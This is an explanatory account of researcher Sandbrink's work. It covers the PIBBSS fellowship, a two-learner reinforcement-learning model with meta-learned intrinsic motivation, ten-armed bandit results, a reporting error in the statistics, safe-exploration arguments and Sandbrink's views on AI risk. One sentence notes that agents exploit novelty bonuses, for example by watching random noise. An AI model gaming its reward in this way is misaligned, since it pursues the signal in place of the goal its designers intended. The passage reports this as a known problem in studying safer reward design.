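The PIBBSS fellowship lasts about three months and pairs researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, with mentors who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The organisers believe that people who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society have knowledge that AI safety could use, but few ways into the field. The first fellowship, in 2022, had 14 mentors and received 121 applications. PIBBSS took 20 fellows, about four of them from neuroscience or computational cognitive science. The fellows joined a six-week reading group on AI risk, then spent 12 weeks on a research project with a stipend of $3,000 a month.

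In *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan (2024), who organised the second fellowship, describe adding six weeks together in a Prague office, three written progress reports and a closing symposium. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. The summer 2026 programme took place in London, and PIBBSS (2026) scheduled its first winter programme for Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027.

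Sandbrink was probably a fellow in 2022, but this is unconfirmed. Nora and Dusan list all 18 fellows from 2023, and Sandbrink is not among them, nor in the symposium programme that PIBBSS (2023) published that September. According to a forum post by clem acs, the third fellowship ran from June to September 2024, too late for a project in that year's conference proceedings. In its review of 2022, PIBBSS names no fellows but praises work on "intrinsic reward-shaping in brains", which would fit Sandbrink's project.

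It is also unclear who Sandbrink's mentor was. PIBBSS thanks Patrick Butlin, an Oxford philosopher who co-authored both papers, for helping with the 2022 programme, but does not say what Butlin did. If the fellowship was in 2022, Sandbrink was working on AI safety by about the time the Oxford doctorate began, and may have come to the subject independently of Summerfield's group.

PIBBSS judged that 6–10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress, but was disappointed by how little they had written up by the end of the summer. It suspected that academic incentives had led some to aim for papers instead of quicker forum posts. Sandbrink's project also came out as academic papers, perhaps two years after it began.

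### Two learners for one lifetime

The first paper, *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, appeared in the 2024 proceedings of CogSci, the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society. Sandbrink wrote it with Butlin, Brian Christian, Linas Nasvytis and Christian Schroeder de Witt. It starts from a weakness of RL as a model of animals. An RL agent usually learns a task over many separate attempts, whereas an animal has one life and can't start again.

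Rewards can also be so rare that an agent learns almost nothing from them. Programmers often add a bonus, such as one for seeing something new, but agents tend to exploit such bonuses. An agent that earns points for novelty might spend its time watching a screen of random noise. Sandbrink and colleagues instead used training to find out which actions to encourage.

Their agent combines two learners. The first starts each lifetime without prior knowledge and, in the basic version, keeps a running average of the rewards from each option. If an option gives a reward of 2 and then 1, its estimate goes from 0 to 2 and then to 1.5. The second is a recurrent network that the team trained by meta-RL over 500,000 simulated lifetimes to increase the reward that the two learners earn together. This training is loosely like evolution, which gives animals instincts before they have any experience.

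In most of the experiments, the second learner sees which options the agent has chosen but not what they paid. Its influence is therefore intrinsic motivation in the team's sense: a push towards certain actions that does not depend on rewards received in the current lifetime. At each turn, both learners give every option a probability, and the agent chooses according to a weighted average:

π_agent = (1 − α) × π_extr + α × π_intr

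Here π_extr is the probability from the first learner, π_intr is the probability from the second, and α sets the second learner's share. The team set α to a high value, 0.5, to make the second learner's effect easy to study. If the first learner gives an action a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0, the agent still takes it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2.

Keeping the learners apart makes the agent easier to understand. The first learner's estimates reflect only the rewards from the options, so a researcher can tell whether a choice came from experience or from the built-in bonuses. If the agent received its bonuses as extra reward, a single set of estimates would mix the two. The separation probably lowers performance somewhat, since the team expects one meta-RL network trained directly on the same tasks to do better.

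The design is also relevant to a philosophical dispute about whether animals are RL agents. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the field, and his colleagues have argued that they are not, because an animal's reward signal comes from its own brain rather than from the environment. On this view, the RL agent is only a part of the animal. Sandbrink and colleagues say their model arguably supports this view, since the part that learns from rewards during a lifetime is only half of the agent. But they add that what is good for an animal is not wholly subjective, and that the animal itself has to learn how to get it. They also point out that if behaviour has several sources of motivation, it may not maximise any single quantity.

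### Results on the ten-armed bandit

The team tested the agent on a ten-armed bandit, a choice among ten options with uncertain payouts. Each lifetime lasted 100 turns. At the start of each lifetime in the basic task, the computer drew the options' payouts from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of them lost points.

For comparison, the team used two hand-made rules. One, called ε-greedy, chose at random on half of its turns and otherwise took the option that looked best. The other, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to options it has seldom tried. In its usual form, the rule picks the option with the highest score:

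score = average payout so far + c × √(ln(turns so far) ÷ times tried)

With c at 1, after 50 turns an option tried twice gets a bonus of 1.40, and one tried 30 times gets 0.36.

These were the average total rewards:

| Task | Two learners | UCB | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payouts each lifetime | 87.7 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| Same best option in every lifetime | 999.9 | 908.2 | 532.7 |
| 10% chance of new payouts after each turn | 47.0 | 43.0 | 20.0 |
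| 20% chance | 32.0 | 33.0 | 18.0 |
| 50% chance | 12.0 | 7.8 | 17.0 |

In the basic task, the best of the ten options gives an average reward of about 1.54 per turn, so an agent that knew it from the start would earn about 154. The team had the ε-greedy rule choose at random on half its turns, to match an α of 0.5. Random turns earn nothing on average, so the rule could earn at most about 77. A version that explored on one turn in ten could in principle reach about 139. The team also set UCB to match the agent's weighting instead of tuning it for the best result. The agent therefore beat both rules at only one setting each, and might not beat them if they were tuned for the best result.

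The second learner can help without seeing payouts because the agent's choices carry information about them. If the first learner keeps returning to one option, that option probably has high payouts, and the second learner can start to favour it too. Early in a lifetime, the second learner spread its push across the ten options, and later it concentrated on one. UCB's bonus instead favours options the agent has neglected. Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that the agent's shift from exploration to habit resembles the way behaviour changes as people grow up, but they did not compare it with data from children or animals.

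The reported statistics for the basic task contain an error. The team trained the agent five times and gives its average as 87.7 with a standard error of 25.9. The t-value in their significance test is the gap between the agent's average and the rule's, divided by that standard error. For UCB the gap is 14.8, so t should be about 0.6, far too small to count as evidence. The paper reports 17.06, which implies a standard error of about 0.9. For ε-greedy it reports 17.08, which implies about 1.6, although both tests use the same five trained agents and should share one standard error.

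These figures can't all be right, and the later workshop paper repeats them. The same check gives nearly the right result for the second task, so a reporting error seems more likely than a faulty method. If the true standard error is 1 or 2, the agent's lead over UCB in the basic task is still clear.

In the second task, the first option gave a reward of about 10 per turn in every lifetime, far more than the others. The second learner had learned this in training and favoured that option from the first turn, which the team compares to innate fear or attraction. UCB has to try all ten options, which wastes nine turns and limits its total reward to about 910. The result shows the value of inherited knowledge, which neither hand-made rule could have, but it is a weak test of exploration.

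The results were mixed in the third task, where the payouts could change during a lifetime. The agent trailed UCB slightly when the chance of a change was 20% and trailed ε-greedy at 50%, which was outside the agent's training range. Most of the gaps are less certain than the reported tests suggest, because the tests treat the rules' averages as exact when each has a standard error of four or five points. With that error included, the only clear differences are the agent's leads over ε-greedy at 10% and 20%.

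Sandbrink and colleagues say the agent's reward fell less steeply than UCB's as changes became more frequent. Between 10% and 50%, the agent lost 35.0 points and UCB lost 35.2, so the difference is clear only in percentage terms. In this task the second learner also received the payouts to alert it to changes, so its push was no longer intrinsic by the team's definition. They suggest that a simple signal of change could replace the payouts but report no test of this.

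### Preventing harm before it happens

The argument for safety depends on timing. If one option would destroy the agent, a penalty for choosing it comes too late to teach the agent to avoid it. A push before the choice can make the agent less likely to take that option. The difference matters most for agents that learn only from what has already happened to them. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to plan ahead might foresee the penalty and avoid the option for that reason.

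With an α of 0.5, however, the second learner can make an action less likely but can't rule it out. In the earlier example, it gave an action a probability of zero, and the agent still took it with probability 0.2. If that probability stayed the same for ten turns, the agent would take the action at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One remedy would be to multiply the two learners' probabilities and rescale the results, so that a zero from either learner rules the action out.

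None of the tasks contained a dangerous action. A bad option typically lost the agent a point or two, which it could soon win back, and no option ended the agent's lifetime. The team concludes that adaptive intrinsic motivation can produce safe exploration, but they measured only how much reward the agent earned. A direct test would include a fatal option and count how often trained agents chose it. *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development*, a shorter version that Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, keeps the conclusion about safe exploration but leaves out the argument about dangerous actions.

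The second learner would also have to learn what is dangerous, and in this design it would do so from earlier lifetimes in which agents had chosen a fatal option. Those choices do no harm in a simulation, but a simulation contains only the dangers its designers thought of. Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the second learner would need training on a very broad range of tasks to cope with new ones.

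### Sandbrink's views on AI risk

While a DPhil candidate at the University of Oxford, Sandbrink explained the wider motivation for this work in the personal statement for the Future of Life Institute. The statement is undated, but in it Sandbrink describes the metacontrol paper as under review at *Nature Neuroscience* and available as a preprint. Sandbrink therefore wrote it between September 2024, when the preprint appeared, and March 2026, when the paper was published. Sandbrink also mentions supervising a student at EPFL who was extending the PIBBSS project, so the statement probably dates from 2024 or 2025, when Sandbrink visited EPFL.

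Sandbrink thinks the main risks from the rapid spread of AI are that powerful systems may have unforeseen consequences and that people may misuse them. In the statement, Sandbrink says AI researchers have a responsibility to reduce these risks and describes two technical interests. One is designing safer reward functions that people can understand, which led to the PIBBSS project. The other is getting deep learning systems to recognise their own uncertainty, because they can be highly confident when they are wrong. An agent that recognised it lacked the information for a decision could wait or ask a person.

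Sandbrink presents the metacontrol algorithm, which estimates how likely a chosen action is to succeed, as a step in this direction and hopes to extend it to other kinds of uncertainty. The algorithm is still a long way from producing an agent that defers to people. In the observe-or-bet game, an agent with no control does best to stop gathering information and keep betting. But if a mistake could do serious harm, an agent that found it had little control should probably stop and ask for help. An estimate of uncertainty makes an agent cautious only if the agent can ask for help and has been trained to do so when it matters.

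An agent might also defer when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training. Recognising such situations is called out-of-distribution detection. A delivery robot trained only in dry weather should detect that snow is new to it before it relies on what it has learned. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists Sandbrink as an author of *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers how to detect unfamiliar situations and evaluate the detectors. Such a detector could help the two-learner agent, whose built-in push is least reliable in situations its training did not cover.

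Sandbrink has also worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which Sandbrink co-wrote with 15 others, applies a framework and methods from neuroscience to interpretability at several levels. Sandbrink had already studied both whole networks and single units in the proprioception research. Because the paper has 16 authors, it is only weak evidence of Sandbrink's own views.

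In the statement, Sandbrink argues that technical research will not be enough. A complete strategy would also have to address the social and political conditions that lead people to misuse AI or neglect safety, and the upheaval that AI itself may cause. Sandbrink does not say there what the affiliation with Concordia AI involved or when it began, and Sandbrink's September 2025 CV lists neither Concordia AI nor the PIBBSS fellowship.
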